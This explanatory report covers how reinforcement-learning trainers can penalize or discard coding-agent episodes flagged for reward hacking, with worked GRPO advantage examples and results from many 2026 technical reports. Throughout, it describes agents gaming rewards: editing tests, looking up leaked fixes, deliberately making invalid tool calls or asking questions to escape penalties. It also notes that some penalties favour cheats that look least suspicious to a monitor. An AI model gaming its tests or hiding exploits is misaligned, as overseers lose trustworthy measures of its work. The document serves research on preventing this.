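# Penalizing the exploit step or rejecting the whole episode: how training can respond to detected reward exploits

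## How an agent's episode becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model so that what it did in high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. Developers use RL to train language models as agents, which work through a task by reading files, running commands and editing code. An agent can sometimes score highly by cheating, and training then makes cheating more likely. Some developers therefore run monitors, meaning detectors of any kind, over the record of what the agent did. When a monitor flags a cheat, the developer can penalize only the few actions that made up the cheat, or can lower the whole attempt's score or discard the attempt. The choice affects what the agent learns from the honest work around the cheat, and how much it stands to gain by hiding the next one.

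An episode, also called a trajectory or rollout, is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final score. In each step of an episode, the agent writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a tool call. A step usually contains many tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces one at a time. At the end, the scoring code returns a single number for the whole episode, called the final reward.

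Agent episodes typically run from 10 to more than 100 steps, according to Zhang (2026), *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of RL methods for language models. In one setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, agents averaged about 64 steps and 131,000 tokens per episode. The only training signal for all that text is one number at the end. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps deserve credit or blame for that number.

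### Reward exploits

A reward exploit, which most of the literature calls "reward hacking", is behavior that earns reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the classic case, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats, and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

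Coding agents have more ways to do this. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how developers usually build a coding task for RL. They take a public repository, roll it back to before a bug fix, and give the agent the bug report. Afterwards they run tests that failed before the real fix and passed after it. An agent can pass by repairing the bug, but also by modifying or deleting tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, or making the program exit early with a success code. If the rollback was careless, the agent may also find the real fix in the repository's leftover history.

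METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task setup, although the same models disavowed such strategies when asked.

Developers can repair the environments. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes using a dedicated "hack agent" to search the coding environments for exploits. The developers fixed what it found and repeated the process until it found nothing more. The agent found many exploit paths that they had never seen in training. They still audited for exploits throughout the training run, which seems right, since one agent's failure to find an exploit is weak evidence that no later agent will.

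The broadest recent comparison of how often current models cheat is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behavior. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. In early December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen had rates of 8.0% and 18.6%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists the tracker's rates for other models: 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

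The small differences in that ranking mean little. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. The benchmark also counts some behavior closer to recklessness than to gaming a score, such as freeing up disk space by deleting a file another team was still using.

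Rates also depend heavily on the task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects several much higher ones. The coding company Cursor had a second model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a software benchmark, and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving it. Rogero also reprints a METR table in which a model exploited the reward in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 70% with "Please do not reward hack" added.

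These figures all describe models after their developers had applied any countermeasures they use, so they are a poor guide to how often exploits occur during training. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic ran large-scale RL, with little to prevent exploits, on many production environments that its researchers knew to be exploitable. The model learned to exploit them because of how the RL update is calculated.

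### The policy-gradient update

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far, and then samples one. Training changes the model's parameters and, through them, these probabilities. The standard way to do this in RL is the policy gradient. ("Policy" is the field's word for whatever chooses the agent's actions, which here is the language model itself.) In one formula:

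$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $y_t$ is the token the model produced at position $t$, and $c_t$ is the model's full context at that point. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make this token more likely in this context. The advantage $A_t$ sets the size and sign of that move. A positive advantage raises the token's log-probability, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged.

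*DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that quite different training methods share this form. Imitating human-approved text, for example, uses a coefficient of 1 on every token. Nearly every way a trainer can respond to a flagged episode changes $A_t$ for some set of tokens, since $A_t$ is the only term in the formula that can reflect whether a token was part of honest work.

Why an advantage, and not simply the reward? OpenAI's *Intro to Policy Optimization* starts from the plain version, in which every action in an episode gets the episode's total reward as its weight. That works on average, but it is noisy. If all rewards are positive, for instance, every sampled action gets a push upward, and learning depends on some pushes being larger than others. Subtracting a baseline, usually an estimate of the reward to expect from that point, reduces the noise and leaves the average update unchanged.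 The proof is short. Probabilities sum to one, so

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid c) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid c) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

and any multiple of this that does not depend on the chosen token also averages to zero. After the subtraction, the weight measures how much better or worse things went than expected.

An agent's episode contains a lot of text that the agent did not write, such as file contents and error messages. *GEAR* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which this text stays in the context but a mask removes it from the update. If an agent runs the tests and the terminal prints "all passed", training adjusts the probability of the command but not of the printout.

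### Four attempts at one task

A baseline requires some estimate of the reward to expect. Many RL methods train a second network to supply it. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without one: it samples several attempts at the same task (64 per question in the original experiments) and compares each attempt with the others. For attempt $i$ with final reward $r_i$, the advantage is

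$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and every token in the attempt receives this same number. *DeepSeekMath* applied this to single written answers to math questions. Agent training carries the rule over unchanged, and *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) spells out the consequence: the one advantage covers all the agent's tokens across all steps of the episode.

From here on, this report uses one small example. An agent makes four attempts at the same coding task, each 40 steps long. It can edit the folder containing the tests that determine its reward, a setup similar to the benchmark in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), which was designed to make such exploits easy. In episode A, the agent fixes the bug and passes. Episodes B and C are honest attempts that fail. In episode D, the agent works honestly for 24 steps, edits the tests at step 25, and passes.

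| Episode | What happens | Final reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repairs the bug | 1 | +1 |
| B | Honest attempt, fails | 0 | −1 |
| C | Honest attempt, fails | 0 | −1 |
| D | Edits the tests at step 25 | 1 | +1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the (population) standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1 and −1. Training therefore reinforces the edit at step 25 of D as strongly as the correct repair in A. It also discourages every honest step in B and C, including any good debugging that did not succeed.

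Such a blunt rule can still teach the agent, partly because much of the bluntness cancels. Suppose all four episodes open with the same command. That command receives +1, −1, −1 and +1, which sum to zero. Over many groups, the actions that end up reinforced are those that appear more often in passing episodes than in failing ones. These include correct repairs but also reliable exploits, which may be reinforced even more because a plausible repair sometimes fails, while a well-aimed edit to the tests does not.

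The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on tasks where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. If A had also failed, the rewards would be 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. D's advantage would rise to about +1.73, while the three honest failures would get about −0.58 each. Training therefore reinforces the exploit most strongly on tasks that the agent can't yet solve honestly.

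If all four episodes pass, every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no update, even if two episodes repaired the bug and the other two edited the tests. An agent that has learned to exploit a task every time therefore gets no correction from that task's final rewards alone.

### Crediting a step with what comes after it

An agent's action cannot affect a reward that it has already received. Stanford's *Policy Gradients* uses this fact to replace the episode's total reward with the reward-to-go, which counts only rewards from the current step onward:

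$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards more. Leaving out past rewards removes some noise without changing the average update.

Suppose the coding task also gave a reward of 0.2 at step 10 for reproducing the bug. Without discounting, the reward-to-go in a passing episode would be 1.2 for steps 1 to 10 and 1 for steps 11 to 40. A penalty is a negative reward, so a penalty at step 25 would lower the reward-to-go of steps 1 to 25 but not of later steps.

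If the only reward arrives at the end, though, reward-to-go changes very little. With $\gamma = 1$, all 40 steps are credited with the final reward, so credit is uniform as before. With a smaller $\gamma$, *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives step $t$ a return of $\gamma^{T-t} r$, where $r$ is the final reward. At $\gamma = 0.95$, step 1 of episode D gets about 0.14 and step 25 about 0.46, so the edit gets more than three times the credit of the first honest step only because it came later.

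To distinguish between steps more usefully, training needs a signal about individual steps. *DeepSeekMath* also tried this. A second model scored each reasoning step, the trainers normalized the scores across the group, and each token's advantage was the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward. In tests with a small model on two benchmarks, this did better than scoring only the final answer. Interest has grown since, and Zhang counts 56 credit-assignment methods for language models from January 2024 to July 2026. Most of this work tries to identify which steps helped. A monitor that flags step 25 instead identifies a step that should not have happened, and the same methods can use that information.

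### What a trainer can change

Suppose, then, that a monitor has flagged step 25 of episode D. With a mask $m_{i,t}$ that is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for tokens that don't, the update for the group follows

$$\sum_i \sum_t m_{i,t}\, A_{i,t}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid c_{i,t})$$

and the trainer has several places to intervene.

If an agent exploits the reward at step 25 of a 40-step episode, the trainer has to decide where to put the penalty. If it goes on the episode's final reward, it applies to all 40 steps. If it enters as a reward at step 25, reward-to-go also carries it back to the 24 earlier steps. The trainer can also write it directly into the advantage of step 25, or of a few tokens within that step, so that it affects only that step or those tokens.

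The trainer also has to decide whether to keep the reward of 1 that D earned by passing, set it to zero or make it negative. In group-relative training, this choice also affects A, B and C, because their advantages are calculated from a mean and standard deviation that include D's reward.

A trainer can separately use the mask, which already removes tool output, to drop all of D from the update, drop only the flagged step, or train only on the flagged step.

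These decisions can be made separately, though they are easy to confuse because familiar responses, such as zeroing the reward or discarding the episode, settle several of them at once. If a trainer writes a penalty into the advantage of step 25 but leaves the final reward at 1 and keeps every token in the update, D's other 39 steps still receive the full +1.

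## Rejecting the whole episode: zero reward, negative reward and discarding

A trainer can respond to a flagged episode as a whole, without working out which steps were at fault. For episode D, the trainer can set the reward to zero, make it negative, or discard D so that it takes no part in the update. *Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 benchmark of such responses, calls discarding "screening". A trainer can discard D before or after normalization, the GRPO calculation that turns the group's rewards into advantages.

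| Response to D | Rewards that enter normalization | A | B and C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0, 1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Zero reward | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Reward of −1 | 1, 0, 0, −1 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Discard before normalization | 1, 0, 0 | +1.41 | −0.71 | no update |
| Discard after normalization | 1, 0, 0, 1 | +1 | −1 | no update |

D's own advantage doesn't settle whether the exploit becomes more likely. A model's probabilities sum to one, so pushing down honest behavior also raises the probability of cheating. The effect is easiest to see if each episode shrinks to a single choice, in which the agent edits the tests with probability $c$. Let $z$ be the log-odds of editing. A small increase in $z$ raises the log-probability of editing at a rate of $1-c$ and lowers the log-probability of not editing at a rate of $c$, so the group's update moves $z$ in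 proportion to

$$(1-c)\,A_D - c\,(A_A + A_B + A_C).$$

When the four advantages sum to zero, this simplifies to $A_D$, which is +1 if the trainer does nothing, −0.58 with zero reward, and −1.41 with a reward of −1. If the trainer discards D before normalization, the three honest advantages sum to zero and $z$ does not change. If it discards D afterwards, they sum to −1 because D's reward still raises the mean used to compute them, and $z$ rises by $c$. With one cheat in four episodes, training therefore still moves toward the exploit, at a quarter of the original rate.

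Discarding after normalization also discourages whatever the agent usually does. An opening command that all four episodes share would now get a total of −1 instead of 0. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, excess negative pressure of this kind can make entropy grow uncontrollably, meaning the model spreads its probability over more and more tokens.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, avoid both problems. They remove flagged episodes from the group before calculating its mean and standard deviation, and those episodes contribute nothing to the policy gradient.

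### Zero reward

Setting D's reward to zero gives it the same advantage as B and C, so a cheat counts the same as an honest failure. This is reasonable if the reward should measure only whether the agent did the task. It also means that on a task where an honest attempt would have failed anyway, the agent gets no extra penalty for a cheat that the monitor catches.

Zeroing can create a training signal in a group that would otherwise have none, such as one in which all four episodes pass, two of them by editing the tests. Zeroing the two cheats changes the rewards to 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the honest repairs get an advantage of +1 and the cheats get −1.

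But zeroing discourages a cheat only if some other episode in the group earns a reward. If A had failed too, zeroing D would make all four rewards zero, and so every advantage zero. D would lose the +1.73 advantage it would otherwise get, but training wouldn't discourage the exploit. A reward of −1 would instead give D an advantage of −1.73 and each honest failure +0.58.

Zero reward is therefore weak on tasks that the agent can't yet solve, and exploits also tend to take over on those tasks. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained small models on LeetCode programming problems and let them rewrite the test function. The models first tried to cheat and mostly failed, because they wrote tests that their own solutions couldn't pass. They went back to honest attempts for a while, then cheated again with tests that always passed. As Wu and Tang lowered the maximum number of correct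 solutions that could contribute to each update from 50 to 10, the honest phase became shorter with each reduction.

Some so-called penalties amount to zero reward. In the coding environment that Wong and colleagues built, code earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, and the standard penalty for cheating is 3. A cheat that would have earned 3.5 therefore gets 0.5, the same as honest code that compiles but fails the tests. A penalty of 1.5 leaves the cheat with 2, four times what the honest failure gets, and Wong and colleagues found that such light penalties did not stop the cheating. A penalty of 6 leaves the cheat with −2.5, clearly worse than the honest failure.

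Subtracting a penalty also differs from setting the reward to zero when a cheat fails. If D edits the tests and still fails, its reward is already 0, so zeroing it changes nothing. Subtracting a penalty of 1 lowers the reward to −1, which discourages the attempt.

### Negative reward

A reward of −1 makes a caught cheat worse than an honest failure. It also changes what the agent learns from honest failures, because the rewards for B and C now equal the group's mean and their advantage is 0. With a larger penalty, their rewards would be above the mean and their advantage would be positive.

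| Reward for D | A | B and C | D | Gap between A and B or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 2.31 |
| −1 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 | 1.41 |
| −2 | +1.15 | +0.23 | −1.61 | 0.92 |
| −10 | +0.72 | +0.50 | −1.72 | 0.22 |

D's advantage never falls below −1.73, however large the penalty. In a group of $n$ episodes, the lowest possible advantage is $-\sqrt{n-1}$, because a very low reward also increases the standard deviation, which divides the reward's distance from the mean. Past a certain point, a larger penalty hardly discourages the exploit any further. It mostly shrinks the difference in advantage between episodes that repair the bug and episodes that don't, and training relies on that difference to teach the model to repair bugs.

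This limit comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which some developers don't do. *MiMo-V2.6* gives a formula that subtracts only the mean. With a reward of zero for D, A would then get +0.75 and the others −0.25. With a reward of −10 for D, D would get −7.75, and the gap between A and the honest failures would stay at 1.

Both zero and negative rewards also discourage D's honest work, because the 24 steps before the edit get the same advantage as the edit, −0.58 or −1.41. Steps that D shares with A also get A's positive advantage, but nothing offsets the negative advantage on honest work that only D did. If only D located the faulty function at step 12, training makes that step less likely, and a reward of −1 does so more than twice as strongly as a reward of 0.

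Over many groups, the lasting harm will probably fall on honest actions that often precede cheating. Reading the test files is a plausible example. It helps an agent understand the bug, but an agent about to edit the tests will usually read them first. Discarding D would avoid penalizing these steps, but the agent would also learn nothing from the good steps in D.

### Discarding, and Cursor's broken tool calls

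If the trainer discards D before normalization, B and C get −0.71 and D gets nothing, so the detected exploit does better than an honest failure. This doesn't matter in the single-choice model, because A's success offsets the two failures and honest behavior averages out to zero. It does matter once the agent can tell a hopeless situation from a promising one.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on real interactions with users. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in training as negative examples.

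Cursor's rule applied to malformed tool calls, not cheating, but a rule that discards flagged cheats would create the same incentive. An agent could avoid the penalty for failing by doing anything that gets the episode discarded, including using an exploit that the monitor catches every time.

It is less clear how far the lesson applies to group-relative training. A real user's request normally produces one attempt, so Composer's rewards were presumably compared across different tasks, a comparison in which hard tasks score below average. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, which removes the incentive to escape from a task merely because it is hard. But the incentive can return partway through an episode. By step 30 of B, the error messages may make failure almost certain, and most honest ways of continuing will get −0.71. Training then makes those continuations less likely, which raises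 the probability of everything else the agent could do there, including an action that leads to discarding.

Jackson and colleagues also describe a subtler version. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. This would have sharply reduced how often Composer edited code, so Cursor changed the reward function to stop it. Asking a question had the same effect as discarding an episode, even though no filter discarded anything, because it let the agent choose an outcome that training did not score as a failure.

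When trainers discard cheating examples from data that the model will imitate, the model cannot use cheating to escape a penalty for failure, because imitation training reinforces every remaining example and penalizes none. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that removing all cheating examples before imitation training kept cheating near zero throughout the RL that followed.

### When every episode in the group is a cheat

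If the model edits the tests in all four episodes and the monitor flags all four, the update does nothing to discourage the exploit under any of the three methods. Zeroing gives every episode a reward of 0, and a penalty might give every episode −1. Either way, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. A larger uniform penalty has the same result, because subtracting the mean removes whatever the rewards have in common. Discarding leaves no episodes to train on.

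How often this happens depends on how far the exploit has spread. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a training run in which the agent could look up the real bug fix in the repository's later history. Without a countermeasure, the share of episodes that ran commands accessing that history rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200.

If the agent cheats in 5% of episodes, and does so independently in each, about six in a million groups of four will consist entirely of cheating episodes. If it cheats in 99% of episodes, the share rises to 96% for groups of four and 85% for groups of 16, the size that both Wong and colleagues and *MiMo-V2.6* use. Cheating tends to cluster on particular tasks, so groups for those tasks will consist entirely of cheating episodes earlier in training than these figures suggest. A monitor switched on late in training may therefore have little effect on the tasks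 where the agent cheats most.

One honest episode is enough to restore a training signal, at least with a negative reward. In a group of 16 with 15 caught cheats at −1 and one honest failure at 0, the honest failure gets an advantage of +3.87 and each cheat gets −0.26. Giving the cheats 0 instead would produce no signal here, because the honest episode also earned 0. The honest episode would have to succeed for the rewards to differ.

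Another remedy is to use a baseline that doesn't come from the group, such as the prediction of a separately trained network. If the network predicted a reward of 0.5 on this task, four cheating episodes with their rewards set to zero would each get an advantage of −0.5. This negative advantage would shrink as the network learned to predict zero, but by then the agent should have become less likely to cheat.

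When Wong and colleagues discard episodes, they still apply the KL loss to them, a separate term that pulls the model back toward an earlier version of itself. They also point out that heavy discarding leaves more groups without usable advantages, which shrinks the effective size of each training batch.

### Advantage Modification

Wu and Tang's method, Advantage Modification, uses a continuous score instead of the yes-or-no flag that the responses so far depend on. They wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations outside coding, one describing a shortcut and the other the proper approach. The average difference in the model's internal activations between the two gives a "shortcut direction". An episode's score is how far its activations point in that direction, and $z_i$ is that score relative to the group, in standard deviations.

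They tested two ways of lowering the reward $r_i$. The additive form is

$$r'_i = r_i - \alpha \max(z_i, 0),$$

and the multiplicative form, for episodes with $z_i > 0$, is

$$r'_i = r_i\,\bigl(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z_i)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at $z_i = 0$ toward 1. Both are one-sided: an episode with a below-average score keeps its reward unchanged. A two-sided version would give such episodes a bonus, and the model could then earn reward simply by suppressing its shortcut score.

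Wu and Tang apply the penalty before normalization so that the group's mean and standard deviation reflect the lowered rewards. In the running example, lowering D's reward before normalization also raises A's advantage, and the four advantages still sum to zero. Lowering D's advantage after normalization would leave A at +1 and the honest failures at −1, as if D's pass had been genuine.

Wu and Tang used Phi-4-mini (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B. They measured how often each model cheated when it could rewrite the tests, and its LeetCode score when it could not.

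| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheating | Phi-4-mini: LeetCode | Llama-3.2-3B: cheating | Llama-3.2-3B: LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests editable, no response | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Tests editable, penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Tests editable, additive form | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Tests editable, multiplicative form | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
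| Tests not editable, no response | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The multiplicative form did best and recovered most of the coding ability lost to cheating. On Qwen3-8B, it cut cheating from 75.2% to 16.0% and raised the LeetCode score from 14.0% to 24.5%. The ordinary penalty from a language-model judge did almost as well on the two smaller models, so only part of the improvement over not responding to cheating is specific to the shortcut score.

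Wu and Tang attribute the additive form's weaker results to its fixed deduction, which is the same for a low-reward honest attempt as for a high-reward cheat. The formulas suggest a further reason. In their setup, a successful cheat earns 3.5 and an honest failure that compiles earns 0.5. If half the episodes in a group are cheats, each cheat has a $z_i$ of about 1. At $\alpha = 2$, the strength they used, the additive form reduces a cheat's reward to 1.5, which is still more than an honest failure earns, while the multiplicative form reduces it to about −1.6.

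The multiplicative form never gives a negative reward at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 2$ its reward is always zero or negative, because $\sigma(z_i)$ is at least 0.5 for every episode it applies to. On Phi-4-mini, cheating fell from 84.0% at $\alpha = 1$ to 24.9% at $\alpha = 2$ and then leveled off, which fits the idea that a cheat must receive less reward than an honest failure.

The same formula removes the whole reward from an honest success whose shortcut score is slightly above average. This could slow learning, but when the tests were not editable, the multiplicative form left LeetCode scores almost unchanged, at 15.0% and 6.8%. Because shortcut scores are relative to the group, a group made up entirely of cheats no longer cancels to zero. Training then favors the cheats whose activations look least like a shortcut, which mildly encourages concealment. These results come from models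 of up to 8 billion parameters writing a single answer to each problem, and they may not hold for long agent episodes, where one suspicious step can sit among dozens of honest ones.

### What developers do with flagged episodes

Several technical reports on coding agents from 2026 describe what their developers do about exploits, and they do not agree on a response.

*MiMo-V2.6* describes a grading model that examines the episodes in a group together. If it confirms that one depended on a leaked or external answer, the trainers set that episode's reward to zero and count it as a failure before recalculating the group's statistics. The grader examines only groups in which some episodes passed and others failed, so it misses cheats in groups where honest repairs and cheats all passed. Confirmed cheats stayed below 2% of episodes throughout training, so groups made up entirely of cheats should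 be rare. The low rate isn't due only to zeroing rewards, because the developers had also searched the environments for exploits and closed them beforehand.

*IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes discarding confirmed cheats from training, and suspicious cases can be flagged for further review. Requiring confirmation limits the harm from false alarms, which can be considerable. If a monitor mistakenly flagged A, the correct repair, and missed D, the edit to the tests, zeroing would give A an advantage of −0.58 and D an advantage of +1.73.

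The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports using a monitor that examines the whole episode but penalizes individual tokens. Across three benchmarks, passes that triggered the monitor fell from 28.57% of attempts to 0.56%, while clean passes, which did not trigger it, rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The same kind of monitor helped train the model and produce these figures, so an exploit it can't detect would count as a clean pass.

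Other developers block the exploit during the episode and let the agent continue. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a rule that blocks any tool call containing both a link to a code repository and a network command such as "git" or "curl". The agent then receives a message that the action is prohibited. For GLM-5.2, Zhipu AI uses a rule to pick out suspicious calls and a language model to judge their intent, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*. The system answers a cheating call with a dummy response. Letting the episode continue avoids the training instability that aborted episodes can cause.

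In the running example, blocking the edit at step 25 would leave D with 15 steps to repair the bug honestly, and its final reward would then be genuine. The blocked attempt would still get the same advantage as the rest of the episode, so if D went on to pass, training would reinforce the attempt to cheat along with the repair. Over many groups, though, attempts that never help should not be reinforced on average.

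Many developers also change the environment so that the exploit no longer works. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes disabling Git commands, hiding the repository's history and blocking most network access. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that agents edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases before its developers added defenses. They now withhold the tests until grading and undo agents' changes to test files. With these defenses, D would fail the original tests and get a reward of 0. The advantages would be the same as if a monitor had caught the edit and the trainer had zeroed the episode, so D's 24 honest steps would still get −0.58.

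## Penalizing only the steps or tokens of the exploit

Whole-episode responses treat D's 24 honest steps like the edit at step 25. A trainer who knows which step contains the exploit can change the training signal at that step instead. There are four main ways to do this: mask the step, add a negative advantage to its tokens, give a negative reward at that point in the episode, or train the model toward a better action there. The table shows D's advantages under each, assuming its final reward stays at 1.

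| Response | Steps 1–24 | Step 25 (the edit) | Steps 26–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Mask | +1 | no update | +1 |
| Add −2 to the advantage | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Reward of −2 at step 25 | −1.41 | −1.41 | +1 |
| Local lesson | +1 | +1, plus a pull toward a better action | +1 |

### Masking the flagged step

To mask the edit, the trainer sets $m_{i,t}$ to 0 for every token in step 25. This removes the edit's +1 without changing the +1 on the other 39 steps. The text of the edit stays in the context when the model is trained on later steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends the usual practice of masking only tool output, but this mask covers one of the agent's own actions, its edit to the tests.

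*SWE-MeM* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses masks of this kind to train coding agents that manage their own memory. The agent has a tool that replaces a range of earlier steps with a summary. It can use the tool badly and still fix the bug, and ordinary GRPO would then reinforce the bad call. In successful episodes, *SWE-MeM* therefore masks calls that cut too much or too little text, cover too short a range, or summarize different steps from the ones they replace. It also masks calls made when less than 5% of the context is left, and any malformed or repetitive tool call. Each mask covers the whole step.

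They do the reverse when the agent runs out of context without ever using the memory tool. They then train only on the late steps where it should have used the tool, so the penalty doesn't reach the earlier work.

Their method beat plain GRPO on both a 4-billion and a 30-billion-parameter model. But it also changed how the loss is averaged, and the ablation tested that change and the masks together, so it doesn't show how much the masks alone helped. The whole RL stage raised the share of solved problems on SWE-bench Verified only from 41.6% to 43.4% for the smaller model and from 58.8% to 60.2% for the larger, so the masks' own contribution is probably small.

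A mask doesn't discourage a behavior by itself, but it can do so indirectly if the trainer applies it only in successful episodes, as Gao and colleagues mostly do. The behavior then still gets a negative advantage whenever the episode fails. This could work against unreliable exploits. In data from *The Verification Horizon*, attempts in which the agent retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% of all attempts. Ordinary GRPO would tend to reinforce the retrieval. With the successes masked, only the failing 28% would count, and they would make retrieval less likely. But an edit to the tests that always works would never get a negative advantage.

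Masking can leave some pressure toward cheating when the exploit is reliable, because in the single-choice model from the previous section, masking has the same effect as discarding D after normalization.

False alarms can also discourage useful steps. *MRC-MMAgent* (2026) describes this problem in a system where a "solver" calls tools and an "inspector" checks its answer. A mask that removes the solver's tokens after an inspector's mistake also removes the credit for useful tool calls. The same calls can still get negative credit in failed episodes, so the agent may learn to use tools less. If a monitor often flags an honest step, such as reading the test files, masking that step only in successful episodes would discourage it in the same way.

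How much of a tool call the mask covers also matters. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) reports experiments with distillation, in which a teacher model supplies a training signal for each token that the agent writes. Masking only the markers around each tool call left 4,424 of 15,441 calls with invalid formatting, compared with 33 of 11,905 when the whole call was masked. A trainer who masks an exploit should probably mask the complete tool call, not just the few tokens that look like part of the exploit.

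In another experiment from the same work, the trainers dropped every negative token signal and kept the positive ones. The agent learned its training task, but on a separate benchmark 7,531 of its 8,573 well-formed tool calls named tools that didn't exist. The experiment used distillation, which differs from training on rewards, but the result is a reason to doubt that leaving out bad tokens can replace discouraging them.

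### Adding a negative advantage

The trainer can discourage the edit directly by subtracting a penalty from its advantage after normalization:

$$A'_{i,t} = A_i - \lambda f_{i,t}$$

Here $f_{i,t}$ is 1 for tokens in the flagged step and 0 elsewhere, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. With $\lambda = 2$, the edit goes from +1 to −1.

The penalty has to be larger than the advantage the exploit earned, which varies between tasks. If D were the only one of the four attempts to pass, its advantage would be +1.73, and a penalty of −2 would lower the edit's advantage only to −0.27. If D were the only pass in a group of 16, its advantage would be +3.87, and the edit's advantage would still be +1.87 after the penalty. A fixed penalty can therefore fail on tasks that the agent can't yet solve honestly. The trainer can avoid this by replacing the step's advantage with −2 instead of adding −2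 to it.

Unlike a whole-episode penalty, penalizing only the exploit steps also works when all four attempts edit the tests, because each edit gets −2 while the honest steps get 0.

The Qwen team's token-level penalty in *The Verification Horizon* appears to be an example of this approach. It reduced both the number of exploits the agent tried and the number that succeeded. The share of attempts that triggered the monitor, whether or not they passed, fell from 37.76% to 1.31%. The comparison was with training that had no monitor, so it doesn't show whether a local penalty works better than giving the whole episode zero reward.

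In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) lower the reward of individual tool calls before normalization. Each step's reward starts as the episode's outcome, +1 or −1, plus or minus a smaller amount for its stage of work. If a tool call matches a known gaming pattern, such as repeating the same command, they lower its reward to −1 unless it is already lower. They then compare each step with steps from the same stage in other attempts. The lowered reward applies directly only to the flagged call.

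In a successful episode, the flag can lower a call's reward from +1.5 to −1. If the episode and the call's stage both failed, the call already gets −1.2, so the flag changes nothing. These step-level rewards also apply only when none of the attempts in a group pass or at least 75% do. In the running example, half the attempts pass, so D's edit would keep its reward of +1.

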